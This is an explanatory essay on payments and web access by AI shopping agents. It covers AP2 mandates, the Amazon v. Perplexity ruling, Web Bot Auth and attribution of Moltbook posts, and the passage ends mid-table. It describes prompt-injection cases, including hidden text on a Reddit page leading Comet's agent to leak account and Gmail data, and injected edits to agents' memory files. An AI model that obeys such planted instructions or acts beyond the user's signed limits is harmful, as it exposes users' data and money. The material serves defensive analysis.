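Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch. In March 2026 Mastercard announced a related specification, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes it as a draft, version 0.1. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry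 body behind passkeys. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees them as a step towards a common foundation for payments by agents.

### What the user signs, and where

Version 0.2 of AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Either mandate can be closed, meaning it covers one finished purchase, or open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

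The shopping agent writes the content of a mandate but must not be able to sign it for the user. It passes the content to a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model in it. The user reads the content there and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The software then signs with a private key that the agent can't reach. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the content has changed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is strict about this separation because it assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and it therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

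The trusted surface could be a bank's app, a digital wallet, the phone's operating system or a browser. AP2 doesn't require a second device, so the surface could also be a non-AI part of the shopping app, on the same device as the agent. This protects the user less than a screen controlled by the operating system, because she has to trust the agent's supplier to keep the agent separate from that part of the app.

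The signing key may not be hers either. In one model, her wallet holds a credential that a bank or another issuer vouches for. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains her consent and signs with its own key, as in several of AP2's sample mandates. The merchant must then trust the company's claim that she agreed. If she later has a dispute with the company, its signature is weak evidence against her.

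Verifiable Intent's chain of signatures starts with the card issuer. According to Legal Context Protocol, the issuer signs a credential, valid for about a year, that ties the customer's identity to a card. The customer then signs the permission and its limits. *The Attestation*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, adds that the record also links her permission to the outcome the agent produced. A draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, divides the limits as AP2 does, into what the agent may buy and how it may pay.

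### Buying with the user present or absent

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it, committing to the items and price. On the trusted surface, the user sees the final basket and payment card and approves that exact purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

If she wants the agent to buy something later, perhaps when a price drops, she has to approve limits instead:

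1. The agent tells her what it understands she wants and writes two open mandates. She approves them on the trusted surface. Each contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. Once the agent has found a suitable purchase, the merchant signs the basket.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key and attaches the open ones.
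4. The credential provider, such as the wallet that holds her card, checks the signatures and the payment limits. If they are in order, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the closed checkout mandate matches the basket it signed, and that the shop and the items are within her limits.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.

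The bank may also receive the payment mandate and a notice that an agent took part. The bank can still challenge the payment and have her confirm it, for instance in its app.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees before she approves | The final basket, price and card | A set of limits |
| Who signs the final purchase | She does, or the agent's provider after she consents | The agent |
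| What the companies check | Her approval of this purchase | Her limits, the agent's signature, and whether the purchase fits |
| What her approval covers | One purchase | Any purchase within the limits before they expire |

The agent reveals only the limits that a company needs to check. If she has allowed three shops, each shop can confirm that it is on her list without learning the names of the other two. AP2 sends her maximum price to the payment companies and not directly to the merchant, who would have an obvious use for it. (The merchant does forward the payment token, though, which may contain the payment mandate.)

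Verifiable Intent also covers purchases made with the customer present or absent. When the customer is absent, it gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for more confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

### Three purchases under a $200 limit

AP2's documentation includes a sample permission to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200, within an hour. Suppose this permission came from the user typing "buy the gold SuperShoes for my sister's wedding on Saturday, up to $200". The sample purchase costs $199. The other details in this table are invented.

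| Purchase | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The listed shoes at $199, delivered on Friday | Shop, item, price and time are within the limits | She gets what she wanted |
| The same shoes at $199 plus $15 for delivery | The total of $214 is over the limit | The credential provider refuses |
| The same shoes at $199, delivered on Tuesday | Shop, item, price and time are within the limits | She pays for shoes that miss the wedding |

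The second purchase fails whether the agent misread the price or a web page tricked it, because the credential provider only has to compare two numbers. AP2 also has an error message that lets the merchant or the credential provider bring her back to approve a purchase herself.

A refusal can do harm if the agent has already completed part of a task. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat with its user's permission. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor stops the process. The refusal is justified, but the user loses the deposit. She could have negotiated with the agency herself, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman propose building a recovery step into the permission itself, though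 they worry that easy recovery would make developers careless about the first check.

The third purchase goes through because the agent left "Saturday" out of the mandate. AP2's standard limits cover shops, items, payees, cards, amounts and payment dates, but not delivery dates. The protocol allows extensions, so someone could define a delivery-date limit. But a merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, so every unusual preference she adds could reduce the number of shops that can sell to her. The IETF draft identifies a related gap in Verifiable Intent, whose limits describe the transaction but not outside conditions, such as whether a venue is open.

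In AP2's sample, the open mandate gives the shoe size in the product code but not in the product's title. If the trusted surface displayed only the title, she could approve the wrong size without seeing it.

The $200 limit also applies to each payment, and AP2 has a separate budget limit for the total of repeated payments. Under the $200 limit alone, an agent could use the same permission for five pairs and spend $995. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. That rule works only if the agent's side follows it, and the designers otherwise treat that side as a potential attacker. The payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A better safeguard, which AP2 suggests as one option, is to keep the agent's key inside ordinary software that checks each purchase before signing.

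For the plumber's invoice, she could sign a permission for monthly payments that names him as the only payee, caps the amount of each payment and allows at most 12 payments. If a thief sent his own details, the credential provider would refuse the payment because he isn't the named payee. The plumber would have to accept AP2 payments. The protocol began with payment methods such as credit and debit cards, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work.

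### Exact values and honest screens

As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) summarise in *Approve What, Exactly?*, older European payment rules already require the code that authorises a remote payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 payment to the plumber can't use it to send €5,000 to himself. The payments industry calls this dynamic linking.

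A closed AP2 mandate applies the same idea to the whole basket. An open mandate fits the rule less well, because she approves a maximum rather than an exact amount. A fingerprint given for "up to $200" may not satisfy a rule written for exact payments.

Another old principle is that people should see exactly what they sign. A passkey doesn't guarantee this, because it signs data without displaying it, so the user has to rely on what the page shows her. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for showing her the mandate's content. In one of its examples, a request to buy a rabbit for $150, the confirmation screen's text and the mandate are in separate blocks of data. The wallet's software has to make sure they match, or the user could sign a mandate for a different purchase from the one shown on the screen.

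Kodathala and colleagues ran tests in which language models, instead of people, acted as approvers. The models caught 98 percent of attacks when code outside the agent wrote the display, compared with 30 percent when the agent described its own action.

These details affect non-repudiation, which means that a signer can't credibly deny having signed. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish between verifying that the user's device signed certain data, which anyone with the public key can do, and establishing that the user saw the data, which also requires that the screen displayed it accurately. AP2 treats mandates that pass its dispute checks as evidence of what the user saw. That is reasonable only if the trusted surface worked properly, which the signature can't prove.

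### The gap between signature and intent

Even an accurate screen and a valid signature wouldn't show that the user wanted shoes on Tuesday. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that better signatures can't prove a person's intent. Bhatia and Neuman go further and argue that intent can only be estimated.

They separate two questions that the word "verified" tends to confuse. Software can give a yes or no answer to whether an action follows the rules, such as a spending limit, and can confirm that answer afterwards. It can't do this for whether the action is what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe her state of mind. Asking her later gives only rough evidence, since her answer may depend on how things turned out. If the shoes would have arrived too late for the wedding but the wedding was postponed, she might say the agent did well.

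Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography of Verifiable Intent sound. It binds the amount, the merchant and the time, and carries the user's open-ended instructions without any claim that it enforces them. They object to the name, which could lead auditors, regulators and customers to believe that the problem of intent has been solved. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, introduced the specification in similar terms in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, asking how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Signed limits help considerably to prevent an agent from doing more than the user asked, but much less to ensure that it does exactly what the user asked.

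The argument is right about hard cases, but intent is clear enough more often than it implies. Anyone reading her sentence would agree that she wanted the shoes by Saturday. The purchase went wrong because the agent left that deadline out of the mandate, which a better translation of her instruction would have included. AP2's specification doesn't cover this translation. Mastercard calls turning delegated intent into enforceable limits "the decisive challenge", and reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

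Verifiable Intent can include the user's original words. AP2's standard mandate fields have no place for them, and its designers want to keep the content of her prompts private. With AP2, an investigator would therefore need the agent's own records to find out that she had typed "Saturday".

Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate, marked as uncertain, of whether the action fits the user's intent. The harder an action is to undo, the more confidence the system should need. AP2's sample shop accepts returns for 30 days, so a purchase of shoes that arrive late is easy to undo, while a non-refundable concert ticket would justify more caution. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult because developers can tune it only against feedback that partly reflects what people will tolerate, and a strict threshold produces more prompts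 and so more approval fatigue.

Such an estimate is also of little use to another company. If a shopping agent reported 90 percent confidence, the merchant couldn't check the figure without reading the user's conversation, which she may not want to share. Companies can share limits more easily. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, for example, uses cryptography to record that each handover from one agent to another traces back to a person's authorisation and its stated scope. But as Bhatia and Neuman point out, it doesn't preserve how confident the first agent was that an action matched that authorisation. AP2's current version doesn't cover handovers between shopping agents.

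### Disputes about authority

Signed limits are still useful because many disputes are about authority and can be settled without knowing what the user had in mind. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that an AI agent has no legal personality under European law. An agent's purchase generally binds the user only if it falls within the authority she gave. The EU's digital identity wallets can carry proof of that authority for a merchant to check, such as a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person.

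If the $214 purchase went through, the mandate would be strong evidence that she hadn't authorised it. The law makes an exception where an agent appeared to have authority, but a payment company that had received her signed $200 limit would find it hard to argue that the exception applied.

In the case of the late shoes, the mandate supports the merchant's position, because the merchant supplied what she had signed for and never saw the word "Saturday". Her better claim is probably against the company that provides the agent. Rida writes that when an agent exceeds clear instructions, the user's recourse shifts to the tool's provider, and that the ordinary legal grounds of mistake and fraud still apply. The dispute only requires examining whether the mandate fairly represented her instruction, not the price or the card.

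She needs records to make that case. AP2 explains how to check them, by recomputing the basket's fingerprint and matching the receipts to the mandates, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep them, how to retrieve them or who decides the dispute. It lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate, and the shopping agent and the payment companies as possible sources of the payment mandate, but doesn't list the user for either. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. To make that possible, the trusted surface should give her a copy of everything she signs.

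## Amazon v. Perplexity and who visits a website when an agent does

Signed mandates work only with sellers that accept agents. Amazon did not accept Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in Assistant can shop for its user. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a law against hacking. To decide the case, the courts had to determine whether Perplexity or the customer was visiting Amazon's computers, which is a legal version of the first question about attribution.

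### How Comet's Assistant shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer and is based on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google Chrome. She opens the Assistant by clicking a tab and types what she wants. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of what happens next, and PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports a fuller one from Perplexity's appeal brief:

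1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window, or a copy of the page's code, and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for the next step.
3. The browser on her computer carries out the step and sends any resulting request to Amazon under her login.
4. Amazon's reply goes to her browser, and the Assistant sends Perplexity a new screenshot.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps but never contact Amazon. Amazon's expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". The Assistant can't log in by itself, and according to the brief, the user must give further authorisation before it buys anything.

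Perplexity also says it deletes the screenshots within 30 days. They are probably the best evidence of what the agent saw before it placed an order, so a customer who wants to dispute the order has to act quickly.

### From a complaint to an injunction

Amazon first objected to a Perplexity product in November 2024. The product, Buy with Pro, made purchases through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. In August 2025, Amazon complained about Comet and tried to block the Assistant. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using agents "to covertly intrude into Amazon's e-commerce websites" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later, and its complaint called the agents' access a trespass that involved "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in JD Supra, *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*).

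The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984, makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Any computer used in interstate commerce counts as protected. Amazon made a similar claim under California's computer-access law.

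On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the case is decided. She seems to have done so reluctantly, saying at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

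### Why the court said the user was the visitor

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They found that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that earlier disputes of this kind were mostly about permission, whereas this court asked who was accessing the computers.

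In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described "access" as entering a computer system itself or a part of one, such as a file or database. The case concerned a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He won because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Perplexity decision used "access" in the same sense. Perplexity had also cited *Van Buren* to argue that the law covers technological harm, such as corrupted files, but not lost advertising. The judges did not need that argument once they had decided the question of access.

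The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". Even if the Assistant can't be the visitor, Perplexity could be, because the definition of "whoever" that the judges quoted also includes companies, and a company can use a tool to access someone else's computer. The court therefore had to choose between the user and Perplexity, and it chose the user because her computer contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers did not.

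The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution.

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that let people manage several social networks from one site. Power's users had willingly shared their passwords, but according to Mondaq's summary of the decision, Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and Power broke the law by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity had also continued after a letter. The appeals court distinguished the two cases because Comet's users, not Perplexity, were entering Amazon's computers, and were doing so from their own machines. Perplexity had drawn another distinction in its brief, that Power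 collected other people's private information without their permission, while the Assistant sees only what its own user can see.

### Amazon's arguments and the outside briefs

Amazon's best argument was about who controls the shopping. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla engineer, quotes Amazon's lawyer at the oral argument: "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops". If the user were the one accessing Amazon, he said, the shopping should continue. He was right that Perplexity's servers are essential, and the court acknowledged that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". But supplying an essential part of the service doesn't necessarily make Perplexity the one visiting the site. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, as Educated Guesswork notes. The agent would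 then keep working without the connection, and Amazon would presumably object just as much.

Amazon also argued, reasonably, that Comet put its customers at risk. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to hand over her Perplexity account and data from her Gmail. An agent that can be diverted like this could also place orders on Amazon or write fake reviews. Educated Guesswork replies that serious flaws in ordinary browsers can do comparable damage, and that this alone seems a weak reason to sue a browser's maker. Perplexity added in its brief that Amazon had offered no evidence of a customer complaint about the Assistant. Whether agents are safe also does not settle the court's question of who had entered Amazon's site.

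Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others asked the court to reverse the injunction. EFF later praised the ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the law. A brief from the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading would discourage journalism and research in the public interest, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Their concern is a strong reason to read a criminal statute narrowly, but a weaker reason to stop a shop from setting its own terms for customers.

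The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They also ruled before any trial, so they were judging only who would probably win.

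### If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers

Only the first arrangement in this table was before the court. The last column extends its reasoning to the others.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | Who chooses the steps | Likely visitor under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet as described to the court | The user's | Perplexity's model, for her task | The user |
| Browser and model both on her computer | The user's | The local model, for her task | The user, even more clearly |
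| Browser on the company's servers, with her login | The company's | The company's model, for her task | Uncertain, perhaps the company |
| Company sends its own commands through her browser | The user's | The company, for its own purposes | Uncertain, with a strong case against the company |

In the third arrangement, which is common among AI agents, the company's own machines would connect to Amazon, as Power's did to Facebook, though the user's instruction and the result could be identical to Comet's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections from their own servers. Following that advice may lower a company's legal risk without giving the user any more control over the agent.

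The location of the hardware might still not be decisive. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, cites the *Cablevision* case, in which a cable company ran a video recorder for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but a company that runs a browser on its servers could make the same argument. Goldman also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through its own network addresses. He expects courts to look closely at what agent companies do for their users, and to hold a company responsible if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

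The fourth arrangement has the opposite problem. As Educated Guesswork explains, the browser carries out whatever instructions the company's servers send, and there is no technical requirement that they come from a user's request. A company could use a customer's browser to collect prices for itself. Every request would come from the customer's computer, but it would be hard to say that she was visiting the site. There is no suggestion that Perplexity does this. But because it is possible, an address in Amazon's log is weak evidence of who directed a visit. Records of the instructions sent by the company that runs the agent are better evidence.

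On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

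*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. A claim about what employees did themselves avoids the problem of treating a tool as the visitor. On December 1, the judge dismissed parts of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This may be because the mobile Assistant contacts Amazon by a different route from the desktop version. If Perplexity's servers make the mobile Assistant's visits, the case could become the first real test of the third arrangement.

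### What the user answers for

If the user is the visitor, Amazon may be able to act against her, because every customer is a party to its Conditions of Use. Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity isn't a party to them. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said its decision doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users".

A customer who uses an agent in violation of those terms could lose her account or, less plausibly, face a claim for breach of contract. She is less likely to have broken the hacking law (the CFAA), because the Ninth Circuit also said in *Power Ventures* that violating a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself for liability. A direct warning to a particular customer might change that, since *Power Ventures* depended on an explicit withdrawal of permission. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against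 users, and the ruling doesn't settle it.

Amazon has already started giving such warnings. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Constantin reports that people who had sent Muse to shop saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta had declined.

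A user can count as the visitor without being responsible for every step the agent chose. Suppose she asks for a 12-pack of paper towels, and hidden text in a product listing makes the agent post a five-star review. By the court's reasoning, she accessed Amazon, because her browser did so during a task she had started. But she neither requested the review nor knew about it. A court would need another reason to hold her responsible, such as a term making customers liable for everything done under their login, or evidence that she had been careless. The agent's maker could be liable for a design that let the agent follow instructions in a product listing, since the Ninth Circuit left such claims open.

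The ruling helps even less when nobody asked for anything like what the agents did, as with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

### Why Comet looked like Chrome

In its complaint, Amazon accused Comet of posing as a human customer using Google Chrome. Every browser sends websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that is supposed to identify the browser. Comet sent the same string as Chrome.

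This is less sinister than it sounds, because other browsers do it too. Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", because websites have long switched off features for browsers they didn't recognise, so browser makers included familiar names. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave, two small Chromium-based browsers, also mostly use Chrome's string. Perplexity's brief says that Comet's string is substantially the same as those of Brave, Microsoft Edge and Opera. The comparison with Brave is fair, but Edge and Opera add a short tag of their own at the end.

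Even if the browser's user-agent string had read "Comet", Amazon couldn't have told whether the user or the Assistant had clicked, because both work in the same browser. Amazon wants the agent itself to declare that it is acting.

Perplexity argues that it has no legal duty to use any particular string, and that Amazon wanted the change so that it could block the Assistant and make customers look at advertisements. Amazon had a financial reason to block it, since it earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 and its advertisers don't pay to show ads to software. The Assistant can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest by what its user wants. Amazon's position on openness also looks selective. Its own "Buy for Me" agent buys from other retailers' websites, often without their knowledge, according to Perplexity's brief.

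Disclosure would still have benefits. Amazon could apply extra checks to orders from agents, or suspend one agent after researchers found a flaw in it. Its records would show that software had placed an order, which would help a customer who later said she hadn't wanted it. But customers could also lose access to the agents they had chosen, or receive different pages from those a person would see. Educated Guesswork compares the case to a website that forbids ad blockers and sues a browser maker for not disclosing one. Makers have little reason to identify their agents as long as doing so is likely to get them blocked.

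### Signed identification with Web Bot Auth

A user-agent string is easy to fake. Any program can send Chrome's user-agent string, and a scraper that copies whole websites can send the string of a well-known agent. Web Bot Auth lets a website use a digital signature to check whether a request comes from the agent it names.

The company behind an agent publishes its public key at a standard address on its website. Before the agent contacts a shop, software signs the shop's name and the period for which the signature is valid. The request includes the signature and a pointer to the public key. The shop, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the key and checks the signature. If someone copies the signature and sends it to a different shop, the check fails because the signed name doesn't match. A one-time number can also prevent reuse at the same shop.

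Engineers from Google and Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, drafted Web Bot Auth on top of an existing internet standard for signing web requests. In 2025, the IETF set up a working group on it, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. In October 2025, the month of the letter to Perplexity, Amazon's own cloud division added a preview of Web Bot Auth to the browser it rents to agent developers, so that their agents would face fewer tests meant to block bots.

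Signing was still voluntary in 2026 and hadn't ended disputes over undeclared agents. Amazon, for example, says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Shops can also still refuse signed agents. Websites that accept only signed agents could make it harder for small developers, or people who write their own software, to use the web on equal terms. Educated Guesswork raises a similar objection to attestation, which lets a website check what software a visitor is running and refuse programs the user has chosen.

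A valid signature is much better evidence of which software acted than a user-agent string, because it shows that whoever held the company's key signed the request. It doesn't identify the customer, who is still identified by her login, and it contains nothing about what she asked for.

The method suits agents that run on a company's servers, where the company can protect the key. With a browser like Comet, a shared key on every user's computer would be easy to steal. Perplexity could instead have its servers sign each request before the user's browser sent it. But Amazon would then have signed evidence that Perplexity took part in every visit, and Perplexity's defence is that the visits are not its own.

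## Moltbook and the limits of judging from outside

A digital signature can show a website which company's agent sent a request, but not what instruction the agent was following. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posed the same problem on a larger scale. Anyone could read the agents' posts, but only the people running them could read the agents' instructions. Everyone else had to guess whether an agent had written a post unprompted or because a person had told it to.

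### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but officially only agents may post. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, designed it for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed at first but soon called it "a dumpster fire". In March, Meta confirmed that it had bought Moltbook.

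An OpenClaw agent's behaviour depends on text files that outsiders can't see. Lewis (2026) describes the main ones in *Autoreflection*. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, and HEARTBEAT.md governs the scheduled times when the software wakes the agent.

These files can have several authors. The owner usually writes the first version or keeps OpenClaw's template. The agent can edit the files later, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make it add whatever they want. Moltbook also supplies instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with the Moltbook add-on regularly downloads a checklist from the site and carries it out. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and added a rule against posting "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48 percent.

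Some posts may not come from an agent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that people can get past Moltbook's entry test and post by script through agent accounts. One spam campaign peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. In Moltbook's first days, an exposed database also let anyone take an agent's key and post under its name.

### One post, two possible origins

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, call this the agent attribution problem and argue that no observer can solve it for a single post. They give each post *p* a hidden variable *z*ₚ, set to 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. The observer has only *X*, which consists of the text, timing, community, votes and replies. They conjecture that an observer can't determine *z*ₚ from *X* if people can give agents any private instructions before the observation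 starts.

They support the conjecture with a construction, which works like this for an invented post:

1. An agent with no specific direction writes a reflection on losing its memory and posts it to a philosophy community at 3 pm.
2. The owner of another agent could have written a private instruction to post the same text, in the same community, at the same time.
3. Other agents see only the post, so they have no reason to vote or reply differently in the two cases.
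4. The observer therefore has the same *X* whether *z*ₚ is 0 or 1.

Real instructions range from "be helpful" to a dictated text. Zerhoudi and colleagues use only these two extremes, reasoning that an observer who can't tell them apart couldn't distinguish the cases in between either.

The construction rules out certainty, but it doesn't rule out evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observer should update as follows:

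odds that a human directed the post = odds beforehand × P(*X* | *z*ₚ = 1) / P(*X* | *z*ₚ = 0)

The construction shows that the numerator is never zero, but not that the fraction equals one. Suppose half of all posts are directed, and directed posts are 20 times as likely as undirected ones to advertise a new cryptocurrency. The odds are then 20 to 1 that somebody ordered such an advertisement.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones, because estimating the fraction requires a sample of posts whose origin is known, and Moltbook doesn't provide one. An owner who wants a post to look spontaneous can also choose instructions that bring the fraction close to one. So the conjecture is roughly right in practice, especially when someone is trying to deceive, but it is too strong if it means that a post's content is worthless as evidence.

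### Reactions faster than a person

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event before a person could have written and sent an instruction, the post is more likely to be autonomous. A slow response proves nothing, because the agent may have been waiting for its next check-in.

Even the fast response does not rule out a human instruction. The owner could have told the agent months earlier to mock any company that reports an outage, and the agent would then post within seconds of the next one. The speed shows only that nobody wrote an instruction about that particular outage after it happened.

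Lewis relies on similar evidence. An account called Dominus, which wrote at length about whether it was conscious, once posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that timing like this rules out human puppeteering. It does rule out a person typing each comment live, but a script could have submitted comments that a person had prepared, and the agent's files could have included an instruction to write about consciousness.

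### What large samples can show

*Behind the Prompt* draws on 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, about half of everything posted in Moltbook's first 12 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored the agents on five signals: reputation points, a verified email address, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, a proven link to an owner's outside account, and the ratio of comments to posts. They then compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent.

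One-time posters made up 52 percent of the bottom group and 18 percent of the top group. The top group was active in twice as many communities on average. It also received 1.6 times as many upvotes, but this may partly result from how the groups were defined, since reputation points on such sites normally come from upvotes. The accuracy of a model trained to predict upvotes fell from 0.640 to 0.586, where 0.5 is guessing, when the researchers drew half of its training data from the bottom group.

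A company could use these signals to decide which accounts' data to trust. They can't be used to estimate how many posts people directed, because nobody has shown that owners of verified agents give fewer instructions. A large sample gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two groups, but that helps with attribution only if people direct one group more than the other.

Other aggregate studies have the same limit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. That result would hold whether owners had dictated most of the posts or none. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) sensibly limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, because it couldn't confirm that every account was non-human.

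### Timing as evidence of human prompting

Outsiders can't compare mouse and keyboard behaviour on Moltbook, because agents post through a programming interface. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts instead. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's early instructions set the interval at four hours or more. Li reasons that an agent left alone will post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at no set time will make the intervals irregular.

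Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Below 0.5, Li classes the agent as autonomous, and above 1.0 as human-influenced. Agents in between are ambiguous. Here are two made-up agents with five posts each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between posts | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 13 |
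| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Squared differences from the mean | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 9, 9, 9, 81 |
| Standard deviation | √(2/4) = 0.71 | √(108/4) = 5.20 |
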